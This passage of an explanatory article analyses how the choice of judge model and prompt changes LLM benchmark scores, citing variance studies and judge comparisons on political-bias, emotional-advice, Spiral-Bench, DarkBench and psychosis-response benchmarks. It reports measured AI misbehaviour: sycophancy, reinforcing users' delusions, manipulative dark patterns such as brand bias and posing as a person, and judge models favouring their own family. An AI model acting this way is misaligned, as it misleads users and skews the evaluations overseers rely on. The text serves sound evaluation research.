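The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, they still made up 68–83%, so no single judge produced the result. Prompt wording on its own and repeating the same judgment each accounted for less than 0.5%. The wording mattered mainly because it affected judges differently. The judges classified 94% of the answers as safe and disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

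The item-by-judge term shrinks as items are added to the benchmark, because a judge's quirks about particular answers average out. The terms for the choice of judge and the prompt-by-judge interaction do not shrink, and together they make up 56% of the variance. By Messing's formula, even an unlimited number of items would therefore cut the standard error by only about a quarter.

Standard errors that did not account for the judges and prompts were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, both here and in a second application about political ideology. An error bar that should be ±3 would appear as ±0.9 to ±1.4.

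Messing also projected the error of 360 possible designs. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight repeats of every judgment would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the 49% comes from spending more. With the original budget, the best designs used fewer items and more judges, which lowered the error by 9%.

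The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary. They also do not describe AILuminate's published scores. AILuminate's first version used several judges, but since version 1.2 MLCommons has used an evaluator it trained itself, which always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Messing discloses that MLCommons paid his salary for the study.

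His second dataset shows how extra data can make an interval less reliable. Three judges, each with five prompts, scored 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and he took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. A correct 95% interval should contain the target in 95% of repeated simulations. Intervals from one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 pairs per sample, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra pairs had narrowed the interval around one judge's average, which differed from the panel's.

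### These judges or any reasonable judges?

The size of the error bar depends on what the score is meant to describe. In the invented example with 400 items, a claim about the average verdict of the three named judges has an error of 1.0, because the choice of judges adds no uncertainty. A claim about the average verdict of reasonable judges in general has an error of 3.6. Statisticians call the judges "fixed" in the first case and "random", or sampled, in the second.

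*CyclicJudge* includes a formula that connects the two cases. If a benchmark draws K judges from a pool of T, and σ² is the variance of severity in the pool, then

judge part of the error variance = (σ² ÷ K) × (T − K) ÷ (T − 1).

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance in scores across a pool of five judges (σ²) was 0.947. As an estimate of the pool's average, a single judge's score has a standard error of 0.97 points, and the average of three judges has a standard error of 0.40. Averaging all five leaves no error from the choice of judges, because it includes the whole pool. For a claim about a much larger population of judges, the same five scores have a standard error of nearly half a point.

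Messing treats judges as fixed in his model because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of models. That population would also be hard to define, since no list of reasonable judges exists to sample from. But his intervals do include the uncertainty about new judges. When he tested his 95% intervals against the average of a fixed panel, they contained it 99–100% of the time, so they were wider than a claim about that panel alone required.

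A political bias score that applies only to the judges used is useful when a developer tracks successive versions of a model with the same judges. It is much less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the model is biased. Anthropic's figure of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, comes from one judge, and few readers want to know only that judge's opinion. Such a score also stops being useful for comparison once the benchmark has to replace a judge. A benchmark could report two error bars, one for the judges it used and a wider one that also covers the choice of judges, provided it names the group of judges to which the wider one applies.

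### Comparing two candidates

Rankings depend on differences between candidates, and part of the judge error cancels from these. In a crossed design, the difference that judge j finds between candidates a and b is

(quality of a − quality of b) + (interaction of j with a − interaction of j with b).

The judge's severity cancels out of the difference between the two models' scores because it shifts both by the same amount. The interaction between judge and model remains, and adding items does not average it out.

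In the first invented panel, judge A put candidate b 4 points behind candidate a, judge B put it 8 points ahead, and judge C 2 points ahead. The 20-point gap in severity between judges A and C does not affect these differences, which vary only because of the family bonuses. The differences average 2, which is the true lead, but their standard deviation is 6, so the standard error of the average is 6 ÷ √3 ≈ 3.5. If the panel is meant to represent judges in general, a lead of 2 ± 3.5 is too uncertain to rank the two candidates, even though the example has no random error. Without a crossed design, differences in severity would also affect the lead. If only judge A had scored candidate a and only judge C had scored candidate b, b would appear to lead by 16.

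Messing's analysis leaves out the interaction between candidates and judges, as he acknowledges, so his error bars describe a score better than a ranking. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it in about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on items from several benchmarks. They used the same general rubric from 0 to 5 throughout. Anand then calculated the highest reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited items:

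reliability ceiling = variance between candidates ÷ (variance between candidates + variance of the candidate-by-judge interaction).

A ceiling of 1 would mean that judges differ only in severity. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a dependable comparison.

| Items from | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
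| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The three judges left out of the last column were a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. Whether one judge is good enough for AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard thus depends on which models count as reasonable judges. The six current judges come from only two companies, so even the better figures are based on a narrow group of models.

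The interaction also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. With one judge scoring MT-Bench items, the smallest difference distinguishable from chance was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. Anand found 17 published MT-Bench improvements, all below this limit, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The limit comes from his rubric and the panel that includes the weak judge, so it does not prove that any particular improvement was not real. Error bars based only on resampling items were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

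Stopping judges from scoring their own answers would not remove much of the interaction, because self-preference explained only 0.8–4.8% of it in Anand's data. Using human raters would not remove it either. On an older set of news summaries, the interaction was 0.07 to 0.13 times as large as the real differences between systems when models were the judges, 0.34 times when experts were, and 0.67 times when crowd workers were.

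Having judges compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model helped far more. In a test with four judges, the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986. The final analysis covered only 11 systems, but the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.934, was above every ceiling for single scores. The comparisons introduced a different error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The result also does not carry over to Anthropic's even-handedness test, because judges could differ in how readily they call two answers similarly helpful, just as they differ in severity.

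### Choosing a favourable judge

If judges differ in severity, a developer can report only the score from the most favorable one. Suppose again that judges' severity has a standard deviation of 6 points. The most lenient of five randomly chosen judges will score the model about 1.16 × 6 = 7 points higher than the average judge, so a developer who tries all five can gain about 7 points without changing the model.

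The choice of judge can change a score even when the judges are accurate. In a study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges that were given the correct answers marked 96.5% of a candidate's answers correctly, on average. But changing the judge model shifted leniency, the share of a judge's errors that favour the candidate, by up to 56.1 percentage points. With errors on 3.5% of answers, a shift of that size would change the candidate's pass rate by about 4 percentage points.

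Messing estimated the possible gain on Chatbot Arena, whose ratings use the Elo system from chess. He assumed that a developer submits 27 variants of equal quality and publishes only the best result, a number taken from earlier research on how many private versions of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before its launch. The expected gain is

gain = expected maximum of 27 standard normal draws × standard deviation of the measurement error.

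The first factor is about 2. The gain was 45 Elo points with human voters and 56 with one judge model and one prompt in their place. A 56-point gain raises an expected win rate of 50% to 58%. Averaging over either five prompts or three judges reduced the model-judged gain to 46 points, and averaging over both reduced it to 32.

These figures come from a small sample, with a median of 163 pairs per model, so much of the gain came from luck in which pairs a model received. Messing also projected the figures to 3,464 votes per model, the typical number at launch. Human voting would then allow a gain of 10 points and the averaged panel 7, but a single judge and prompt would still allow 41, because more votes don't reduce the error that comes from using one judge and one prompt.

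The simulated developer can choose the judge and prompt as well as the sample. A benchmark can remove that choice by fixing its judges and prompts in advance, but its scores will still contain error from the particular judges it uses. The simulation also does not cover a developer who knows the judge and could train a model to score well with that judge.

### A judge that repeats itself perfectly

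Running a judge several times on the same answers is a common reliability check that can expose a noisy judge. When Yagubyan had two judges repeat their scores 50 times, the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if every repeat matched, was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini.

In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. Zhu points out that the coefficient would have been the same however good or bad the judge was. A program that scored answers by counting their words would also give identical scores each time. Repeating the scoring measures only the randomness in one judge's output under one prompt, so it doesn't show how much scores would change with a different judge or a differently worded prompt.

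Another common statistic, internal consistency, avoids the need for repeats. It measures whether answers that meet one criterion of a rubric also tend to meet the others. For K yes-or-no criteria, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient is

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × [1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores],

where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from known parts, so that the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the criteria. Its KR-20 was 0.5223, while the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. Someone who took 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge would have drawn the same conclusion about a judge that made no mistakes.

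The close match was partly luck, because the judge's mistakes clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. In Zhu's simulations, with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Similar answers produce a low coefficient even if the judge is accurate. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a related coefficient to compare judges on the same benchmark, but Zhu warns that clustered mistakes could still make a worse judge look more consistent.

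Coefficients that do compare several judges can also be low because the candidates score alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.60 for a safety dimension, below the usual 0.80. Nearly all the candidates scored close to the maximum, which left little difference between them to detect. The judges did not disagree unusually often. The reliability coefficient of a political-bias benchmark could fall in the same way, with the same judges, if most candidates become even-handed. Error expressed in points is easier to interpret because it does not depend on how far apart the candidates' scores are.

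Zhu recommends also calculating each coefficient on correct verdicts to show what a perfect judge would get. This is rarely possible for bias or tone, but a benchmark can still vary something that should not matter. Zhu proposes having a judge score 210 answers under three equivalent wordings of its instructions. In simulations, the method detected a judge's sensitivity to wording even when the judge always repeated its scores under the same wording. The variance estimates averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but estimates from single studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, so three wordings are too few to measure this sensitivity well. Zhu has not yet tried the method on a real judge.

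Varying the judges and wordings would give a benchmark a more realistic error bar, but a score can be consistent across judges and still be wrong. On the older set of news summaries, Anand went from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' verdicts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

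## What have bias, tone and alignment benchmarks found when they changed judges?

Most of the evidence so far on how judges differ comes from essays, news summaries and factual questions. Researchers have also had a second model, or people, rejudge the answers from several benchmarks of bias, tone and alignment. They report two kinds of agreement. Agreement on single answers is how often two judges give the same verdict on an answer. Agreement on candidates is how closely the candidates' average scores, or their order, match under the two judges. Either can be high while the other is low.

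### Even-handedness with a Claude judge and a GPT-5 judge

In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the six candidates. As a check, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 judge a sample of the answers with the same rubric. The check also covered how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often candidates refuse requests, which were secondary measures.

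| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on the even-handedness of a pair | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of candidates' even-handedness scores | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of opposing-perspectives scores | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of refusal scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on single pairs almost as often as Opus 4.1 did, but its candidate scores were much less close to Sonnet 4.5's, probably because its disagreements were concentrated on one candidate. For example, if two judges disagree on 8% of all pairs and the disagreements are spread evenly over six candidates, every score moves by a similar small amount, but if they all fall on one candidate, they affect 48% of its pairs.

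Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on 250 prompts, Claude and GPT-5 differed most when judging Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. Under the rubric, both answers should have similar depth, engagement and evidence, so Claude's ratings seem closer to it, but a reader who mainly wants a polite and neutral tone might prefer GPT-5's.

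Part of the gap may come from how Anthropic obtained the verdicts. It calculated Claude's from the probabilities the model gave to each option, but took GPT-5's from its written output because GPT-5's probabilities were unavailable. Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

The judges would also reach much of their 92% agreement by chance, because most pairs pass. The six candidates' scores average 89.5%. If GPT-5 passed the same share of pairs but picked them at random, the two judges would still agree 81% of the time (0.895² + 0.105²). Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This figure is rough because GPT-5 judged only a sample and may have passed a different share.

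Anthropic reports that human raters agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar test. The models' agreement rate was higher, but as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, that does not by itself make them better judges than people.

These results don't settle whether a Claude judge favours Claude. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the two Claude models came third and fourth for even-handedness. They came first and second for acknowledging opposing perspectives, at 46% and 35%, with Grok 4 just behind at 34%. A judge could add a few points to both Claude models' scores without lowering the even-handedness correlation much, because the correlation covers only six models and is dominated by Llama 4, which scored 23 points below the next model. Double-centring the scores from the Claude and GPT-5 judges would be a more direct test. Anthropic has published its prompts and rubric, so other researchers could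 run this test with more judges.

### OpenAI's judge and OpenAI's models

OpenAI did less to check the judge in its political-bias evaluation. GPT-5 thinking judged four OpenAI models, including itself, on about 500 questions. The questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording to an equally charged conservative one. OpenAI used its own reference answers to check the judge while refining the rubric, but reports no second judge from another company.

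The main result is that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The worst scores for the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 30% reduction is about 0.03 or 0.04 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel did. The two tests are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but self-preference as large as researchers have measured elsewhere would be enough to produce an improvement this small. GPT-5 instant, which was not the judge, also improved, but a preference for closely related models could explain that too.

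OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. This is an absolute rate, so a stricter judge would raise it even if it ranked every model in the same order. OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The size of this gap depends on where the judge places the political centre, and a left-leaning judge might miss some of the slant in answers to liberal questions.

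Readers with different political views would be a useful second set of judges. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Neither company's post compares its judge's ratings with those of readers from both parties.

### Twenty judges of emotional advice

The largest experiment on tone is in *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024). Twenty models from eight organisations gave advice on 100 interpersonal conflicts. In one, a person's younger brother is being bullied and begs them not to tell their parents. All 20 models then judged the advice by comparing each answer with one from a fixed reference model, Qwen 1.5 32B. They judged each pair in both orders and could not call a tie.

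In the published results for each judge, 15 of the 20 judges gave their highest score to Qwen 1.5 110B. GPT-4o, which was then often used as a benchmark's only judge, gave its highest score to itself. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet also ranked GPT-4o first, Llama 3 8B ranked the larger Llama 3 70B first, and one judge ranked GPT-4 Turbo first. With only one of these judges, the benchmark could therefore have had any of four winners.

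The judges agreed about as much on last place, which 16 of them gave to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its answers averaged 115 words, although the prompt suggested a limit of 250. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 228 words and came fourth. The judges may have agreed about Gemini 1.5 Pro because they all disliked short answers, regardless of the quality of the advice.

To compare the judges with people, Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 participants, who made 1,343 choices between answers from nine of the models. Pairs of people agreed on 51.9% of choices, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People agreed with individual judges 52.2% of the time and with the panel's majority 54.2% of the time. Yet the panel's ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. This is possible because combining many votes can reveal a small overall preference even when individuals often disagree.

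Smaller panels came close to the full one:

| Judges | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of candidates told apart |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, each vote counted separately | 0.92 | 90.5% |
| Four leading models on Chatbot Arena | 0.88 | 79% |
| The smallest model from each organisation | 0.88 | 71% |
| Average single judge | | 53.3% |

With nine candidates, the difference between 0.92 and 0.88 could come from a couple of neighbouring models swapping ranks. One judge, DBRX, reached 0.917 alone. The human ranking is also uncertain because people agreed so little. These figures therefore cannot show that 20 judges rank the candidates better than four.

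The last column gives the share of candidate pairs whose error bars do not overlap. Zhao and colleagues calculated the full panel's 90.5% as if the judges' votes were independent, which makes the error bars too narrow if the judges share mistakes. When they took a majority vote first, the figure fell to 73.7%, the same as Mistral Large alone.

They also simulated random panels of 1 to 19 judges with 10 to 100 conflicts. Rankings became more stable with more judges or more conflicts, but the gains were small beyond about nine judges and 50 conflicts. Once a test had 20 to 30 conflicts, adding a judge helped more than adding a conflict. The simulations measured how far a ranking would move in a new trial, not whether the ranking was correct.

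The choice of reference model may have introduced an error that changing the judges would not reveal, because all 20 judges compared answers against the same reference model. Qwen 1.5 110B ranked first, and the reference was a smaller model from the same family. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this gave Qwen 1.5 110B an unfair advantage, since it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena.

Twelve of the 20 judges showed self-preference, scoring themselves higher than the panel did, and Llama 3 8B did so by the largest margin. Removing those scores left the ranking broadly the same, as expected, since each model supplies only a twentieth of the votes on itself.

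Benchmarks with only one judge lack this protection. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges against labels from professional counsellors. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro because its results were more stable and its weakest performance was better than the others'. Those are sensible reasons, but they do not show how much the benchmark's ranking would change with another judge.

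### Flattery and escalation in long conversations

Paech's *Spiral-Bench* tests whether a model gradually reinforces a user's false beliefs over a long conversation, even if single replies sound harmless. Another model plays a suggestible user who talks to the model being tested. A judge then reads the transcript in sections and records protective behaviour, such as pushback, and risky behaviour, such as flattery, emotional escalation and harmful advice. It also rates the strength of each instance.

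GPT-5 is the benchmark's judge and has also been scored on it. In early results reported by The Decoder, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Self-preference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, but it could affect comparisons among the leading models. The example command in Paech's instructions lists GPT-5 twice as the judge, which would not reduce any self-preference.

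*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check. It adapted the benchmark to audit ChatGPT, running 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the ordinary chat interface and half through the programming interface (API). Two research assistants and GPT-5 scored every reply for eight behaviours.

The two human assistants' scores for these behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, which rose to 0.52 when Kirgis and colleagues grouped the behaviours into positive and negative. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant. The main results were the same whether the researchers used one assistant's scores, the other's or GPT-5's. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, according to the human scores.

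ChatGPT-5's lead over ChatGPT-4o therefore did not depend on GPT-5 favouring itself. But all the candidates came from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether a GPT-5 judge favours OpenAI models over Claude or Gemini.

Other parts of the test made a bigger difference than the judge. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later and found that its behaviour had reversed. Researchers who changed a benchmark's judge during those two months could easily have mistaken this reversal for an effect of the new judge.

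The simulated user may also affect scores. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well on the author's own test. The author thinks Claude is vulnerable to the particular personality of Spiral-Bench's simulated user. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation or isolate the effect of the judge.

### Manipulative behaviour under three judges

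The clearest comparison of judges on an alignment benchmark is DarkBench, which tests for dark patterns, or design tricks that manipulate users. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 660 prompts to 14 models. Three judges from different companies then marked each of the 9,240 answers for the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke:

- brand bias, or promoting the developer's own products
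- user retention, or cultivating a false friendship with the user
- sycophancy, or bending the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs
- anthropomorphism, or posing as a person
- harmful generation, or producing dangerous content
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it

The table shows how often each judge found each pattern. The last column gives each judge's agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, in the same order as the judges.

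| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% | 0.49, 0.49, 0.44 |
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% | 0.62, 0.72, 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% | 0.57, 0.27, 0.73 |
| Anthropomorphism | 18% | 40% | 35% | 0.75, 0.64, 0.69 |
| Harmful generation | 56% | 50% | 55% | 0.98, 0.90, 0.96 |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% | 0.56, 0.46, 0.42 |
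| All categories | 32% | 43% | 48% | 0.75, 0.70, 0.71 |

The paper's headline result, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations, is based on GPT-4o's judgments alone. With Claude as the judge, the figure for the same answers would have been 32%. The three judges agree with people to almost the same extent overall, so their agreement scores would not have revealed this difference.

The published statistics also make it possible to estimate how often people found dark patterns. Let A be the share of labels on which a judge and people agree, and J the number of cases both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. Then

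share flagged by both = J × (1 − A) ÷ (1 − J).

For GPT-4o, A is 0.86 and J is 0.71, so GPT-4o and people both flagged 0.71 × 0.14 ÷ 0.29 = 34% of cases. If the paper's "agreement on yes" of 0.96 is the share of people's positive labels that GPT-4o also gave, people flagged 0.34 ÷ 0.96, or about 36%. The other two judges' figures give human rates of 34% and 35%. These rates are close to Claude's 32% and well below the headline rate. For sneaking, the same calculation gives a human rate of 51–54%, against GPT-4o's 79%. People may have missed some cases, but if their labels are the standard, the headline rate is too high.

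All three judges ranked the models in almost the same order. They gave the four Claude models the lowest average rates and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B the highest. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the averages from the Claude and GPT-4o judges is 0.99. A developer could therefore rely on DarkBench to compare these models overall, but not to measure how often any of them manipulates users.

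Averages over six categories can still hide disagreement between judges within one category. Kran and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B showed brand bias and Mixtral 8x7B showed none, and suggest that Meta's other products may explain the difference. The GPT-4o judge found brand bias in 26% of Llama's answers and 8% of Mixtral's. The difference they try to explain nearly disappears with the Claude judge (7% and 5%) and the Gemini judge (7% and 6%).

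Kran and colleagues also report that the Gemini judge was lenient about brand bias in its own family. The Gemini judge flagged 14% of the Gemini models' answers on average, compared with 11% for the Claude judge and 32% for GPT-4o, so the raw rates do not show this leniency clearly. Comparing the Gemini models with the other candidates under each judge largely removes the effect of the judge's overall severity. The Gemini judge flagged the Gemini models 6.7 percentage points less often than the other candidates, Claude flagged them 4.1 points less often, and GPT-4o flagged them 3.6 points more often. Most of the apparent leniency comes from the contrast with GPT-4o, which might instead have been unusually hard on Gemini.

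The Claude models' good results do not depend on a Claude judge. Averaged over all categories, their rate was 17 points below the other candidates' with Claude as judge, 18 points below with Gemini and 22 points below with GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current judges treat models from their own families. The comparison was possible only because Kran and colleagues published each judge's results separately. Anthropic's pilot of its Petri audit also used several judges, and averaging their scores would not show whether one of them favoured its own developer's model.

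### Replies to users with signs of psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) compared single judges with a panel on a narrower safety problem, how models reply to users with delusions or hallucinations. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages from such users and collected replies from four models. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped them write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to recommend professional help.

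Two people without clinical training, advised by clinicians, applied the criteria to all 64 replies and then settled their disagreements through discussion. Before the discussion, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the final human labels at 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi K2 at 0.56. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, which is much higher than Kimi alone but no better than Gemini alone.

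Agreement with people depended more on the criterion than on whether Gemini or the panel was the judge. The panel's agreement with people was 0.97 on whether a reply lacked a referral to professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. A referral is easy to spot, but Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is too abstract, which would make it hard for any judge to identify consistently.

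None of the three judges came from a company whose model was being tested, so none could have favored its own company's model. The study compares the judges on single replies and does not rank the four candidates, so it does not show whether Kimi's extra disagreements would have changed which candidate looked safest. The figures for individual criteria are also uncertain because they come from only 64 replies across 16 cases.

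Spiral-Bench counts pushback against a user's false belief as protective, whereas this rubric counts challenging a delusion as a failure, because Reese and colleagues think a challenge may lead the user to look for more reasons to believe it. The two tests involve different kinds of users, and both positions may be reasonable. But the same reply could raise a model's score on one test and lower it on the other, even if every judge read it the same way.

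### Where did changing the judge matter most?

| Test | Judges compared | Single answers | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% agreement | Correlation of 0.86 across six models |
| Tone: emotional advice | 20 models and people | 52–54% agreement | Rank correlation of 0.92 across nine models |
| Tone: flattery and escalation | GPT-5 and two people | Correlations above 0.41 | Main results unchanged across two models and two interfaces |
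| Alignment: dark patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Chance-corrected agreement with people of 0.75 and 0.71 | Rank correlation of 0.99 across 14 models, but average rates of 32% and 48% |
| Alignment: psychosis | Three models and people | Chance-corrected agreement of 0.56–0.75 | No ranking |

The largest clear shift in an average score was on alignment, where DarkBench's overall rate rose by half when GPT-4o replaced Claude as the judge. Judges agreed least about candidate models on bias, where the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5's scores fell to 0.76 for acknowledging opposing perspectives. Individual verdicts were least consistent on tone, but people disagreed with one another just as much.

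These results are too weak to establish whether bias, tone or alignment scores are most sensitive to the judge. They use different statistics, and the gaps between candidates' scores vary from test to test. Rankings are much easier to reproduce when average rates run from 30% to 61%, as they did on DarkBench with GPT-4o, than when four of six candidates are within three points of one another, as on the even-handedness test. The judges also range from mid-2023 models to GPT-5, and the only comparison between companies on bias comes from a developer testing its own product.

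Differences within a single benchmark are easier to interpret because the judges and candidates stay the same. On DarkBench, changing the judge moved the rate of harmful generation by at most 6 points and the rate of sneaking by 30. In the psychosis study, agreement was nearly perfect for missing referrals and poor for embellishment. Judges seem to differ least about behaviour that is visible in the text and most about behaviour they must infer from what the answer implies or leaves out. If so, political bias should be among the categories most sensitive to the choice of judge, since one-sided coverage often omits things. Testing this would require the same judges to score the same candidates on bias, tone and alignment, with human ratings for each.

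## What does the average of a category measure?

The invented panel gave candidate a a mean of 72 for even-handedness, although its true score was 70. Writing the category mean as a sum shows where such a difference comes from:

category mean = quality − severity + (n ÷ J) × family bonus + other interactions + noise.

- Quality is the candidate's average true quality on the benchmark's items.
- Severity is the average severity of the panel's judges. A strict panel has a positive value, which lowers the mean.
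- The family bonus is the number of points a judge adds for a candidate from its own family. The panel has J judges, and n of them belong to the candidate's family.
- Other interactions are whatever else particular judges add or take away for this candidate, such as points for its formatting, averaged over the panel.
- Noise is random variation in the candidate's answers and the judges' verdicts.

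In the invented panel, the judges' severities average zero and one judge in three belongs to candidate a's family, so the mean for candidate a is 70 − 0 + (1 ÷ 3) × 6 = 72. With one such judge on a panel of twelve, the same 6-point bonus would add half a point to the mean.

### What cancels when two candidates are compared

In a crossed design, the judges' severity and the general difficulty of the items cancel out of the difference between two candidates, but the other interactions and some noise remain.

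The family bonus cancels out when two candidates are compared only if each has the same number of judges from its own family on the panel and those judges give the same bonus. Candidates a, b and c have one each, so the bonus does not affect their order. Suppose a fourth candidate, d, comes from a family with no judge on the panel and has a true quality of 73. Its mean score is also 73, so it ranks below candidate b, whose mean is 74, even though d's true quality is one point higher than b's. A small developer that supplies no judges could lose places on a leaderboard this way.

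### Means from different panels

Severity no longer cancels out when the two means come from different panels, or from one panel before and after a judge is updated. If a new version of judge A is 12 points stricter, the panel's average severity rises from 0 to 4, and the same answers from a, b and c get means of 68, 70 and 68 instead of 72, 74 and 72. If only the new panel scores candidate d, it gets 69. Compared with the others' old means, that score makes d look like the least even-handed of the four, although it is the best.

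If the new panel rescored the old candidates, d would score higher than a and c. It would still be a point behind b, because b keeps the 2 points from its own family's judge.

Changing the form of the rubric can affect scores much as changing the judge does. In his study of student essays, Sunkavalli also asked the judges for one overall score instead of five competency scores. On the same essays, this changed individual judges' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A mean of scores on separate criteria is therefore not comparable with a mean of overall scores, even if the judges and answers are the same.

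### Do overall verdicts follow the criteria?

The sum treats quality as one quantity, but a category often combines several criteria. OpenAI's score for political bias, for example, covers five axes. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their verdicts on the individual criteria, and whether the criteria measure different things.

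The experiments used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. A judge model compared each candidate's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. It gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. Each verdict had five levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

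Their first diagnostic, schematic adherence, predicts the overall verdict from the five criteria:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + ε.

Each β is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts, and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. Feuer and colleagues tried a version with curves and combinations of criteria, which explained only 2–4 percentage points more. The table shows what this version left unexplained.

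| Judge | Unexplained variance in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how often judges ignored the rubric. The judges were told to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, but the regression uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge scores maths answers only on correctness and poems only on style, and sees equal numbers of each. If correctness and style are unrelated and vary equally, fixed weights explain only half of the variance in its verdicts, even though the judge followed its instructions. The overstatement is smaller if the judge gives an answer nearly the same score on every criterion, because then the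 weights hardly affect the total.

Formatting failures may also have contributed. When a program could not extract a verdict, Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference". In the runs without reasoning, this happened for 13–21% of the DeepSeek judge's criterion verdicts and 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. All four judges are now old, so the table is weak evidence of how well current judges follow a rubric.

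The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, averages three quantities:

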